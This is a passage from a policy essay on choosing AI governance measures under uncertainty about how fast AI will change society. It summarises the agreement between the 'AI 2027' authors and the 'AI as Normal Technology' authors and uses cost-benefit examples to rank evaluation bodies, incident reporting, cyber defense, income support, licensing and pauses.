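Some measures are hard to undo. A government can close a testing office within months, but it can't quickly reverse a new tax system. An official who expects to learn more soon should therefore start with reversible steps. Inaction can also be irreversible, since nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it for download. A measure that turns out to be unnecessary may also reduce public trust, though research on false alarms has produced mixed results.

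### What two opposing groups agreed on

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, set out what people with very different expectations about AI agreed on. Narayanan and Kapoor expected gradual change. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a third *AI 2027* author thought companies would more likely than not automate AI research and reach superintelligence within a decade. Their median dates for "strong AGI", which could do virtually everything people can, equally well but faster and more cheaply, were 2030, 2035 and 2033. These were two to four years later than their April 2025 dates. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the project's timelines had since become slightly shorter, as of the summer of 2026.

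All five agreed that nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not let current systems control anything critical, such as nuclear weapons or data centers. They wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test systems during and after training, and governments to build their own technical expertise. They also supported using AI to defend against cyberattacks and thought a rapid, secret improvement in AI's abilities would be dangerous.

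The two skeptics also accepted that their view would have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI were developed and in use within ten years. A prediction that specific helps an official more than a general warning about hype, because she can plan what to do if it fails.

The five people who agreed do not represent the field, and all of them were willing to regulate AI companies. They took no position on licensing, pauses or income support, whose value depends more on how fast AI changes the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, has discussed why a "middle ground" between the two views is hard to find. The five could agree on steps for the next few years without agreeing on what would follow.

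### Measures for slow and fast change

The table sorts six measures by whether they are likely to be worth their cost. The sorting is a judgment, because nobody has tested most of the measures against the harms AI may cause.

| Measure | If AI changes society slowly | If it does so fast | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation bodies | Worthwhile: buyers learn which tools work | Worthwhile: officials learn of dangerous abilities sooner | Tests miss what systems do in real use |
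| Incident reporting | Worthwhile: regulators see common failures | Worthwhile: small failures give warning of large ones | Companies underreport |
| Cyber defense | Worthwhile: criminals already use AI | Worthwhile, and more urgent | New tools help attackers |
| Income support | Broader unemployment insurance is; a new system probably isn't | Both are | Money goes to people who would have found work anyway |
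| Licensing | Doubtful, except for risky uses such as medicine | Worthwhile if regulators can judge the systems | Rules outlast the systems they were written for |
| Pauses | Mostly a cost | Worthwhile if somebody uses the time | Rivals continue |

Skepticism about the speed of change should make little difference to whether the first three measures are worthwhile. Suppose an evaluation body costs 1 and saves 2 if change is slow or 10 if it is fast. It is worthwhile either way. Now suppose a new income system costs 4 and saves nothing if change is slow or 20 if it is fast. It is worthwhile only if the chance of fast change is above 20%. The argument between skeptics and enthusiasts therefore matters much more for income support, licensing and pauses, which also tend to cost more.

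Testing and reporting cost little compared with the losses they might prevent. Britain's AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in grants for projects that protect society from AI's harms. A £4 million program that would avert a tenth of a £1 billion loss is worth funding if the chance of that loss is above 4%. The program's effectiveness is uncertain, though, because Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well such measures work against AI harms.

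Unemployment insurance works somewhat like an if-then commitment, because the government pays out more only when more people lose their jobs. Bengio and colleagues report that by late 2025 AI had not affected overall employment, but that demand for early-career workers had fallen in some exposed occupations, such as writing. Broader insurance would help those workers now and more people later if the losses spread. But it would not replace the tax revenue that Bregman expects Europe to lose, so a government that takes fast change seriously would need something larger.

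Skeptics and enthusiasts may be less divided over licensing than the table suggests. Marcus, a skeptic, wants approval before release because he considers today's models already dangerous. If he is right, licensing could be worthwhile even if change is slow. A pause is harder to justify under slow change, but companies could commit in advance to pausing only if a test produces a particular result.

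### Removing weak hazards from the list

Governments can't pay for every measure that passes the test, so it matters which hazards they take seriously. Suppose a government can afford two measures, each of which costs 1 and would halve the loss of 20 from a different hazard. Advocates put the chances of three hazards at 30%, 20% and 15%, and the government prepares for the first two. A skeptic then shows that the evidence for the first is poor and that its chance is closer to 3%. At that chance, preparing for it costs 0.7 more than it saves on average, while preparing for the third would save 0.5 more than it costs. Switching from the first to the third therefore gains the government 1.2 on average.

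Researchers can check the tests behind a warning. Many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are meant to, for example because a model can use a shortcut to answer a multiple-choice question. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that even a superhuman score on a programming test does not mean that AI can replace programmers. They also contributed to the international assessment, as did Hinton, so skeptics and people who fear catastrophe are already reviewing some of the same evidence.

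Remedies need checking as well. Watermarks, hidden signals that identify text or images as AI-made, are a popular answer to fake videos, but people can often remove or alter them. A plan that relied on watermarks alone would have a low *e*, and the money might do more good elsewhere.

But a hazard may exist even when the evidence for it is weak. Testers often miss dangerous behavior in a system, especially when the company limits their access or time. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The tests did not prove that the models would help, but the companies needed only a chance of harm high enough to justify the cost of the safeguards. Scrutiny is a reason to drop a hazard from the list only if it brings *p* below the threshold.
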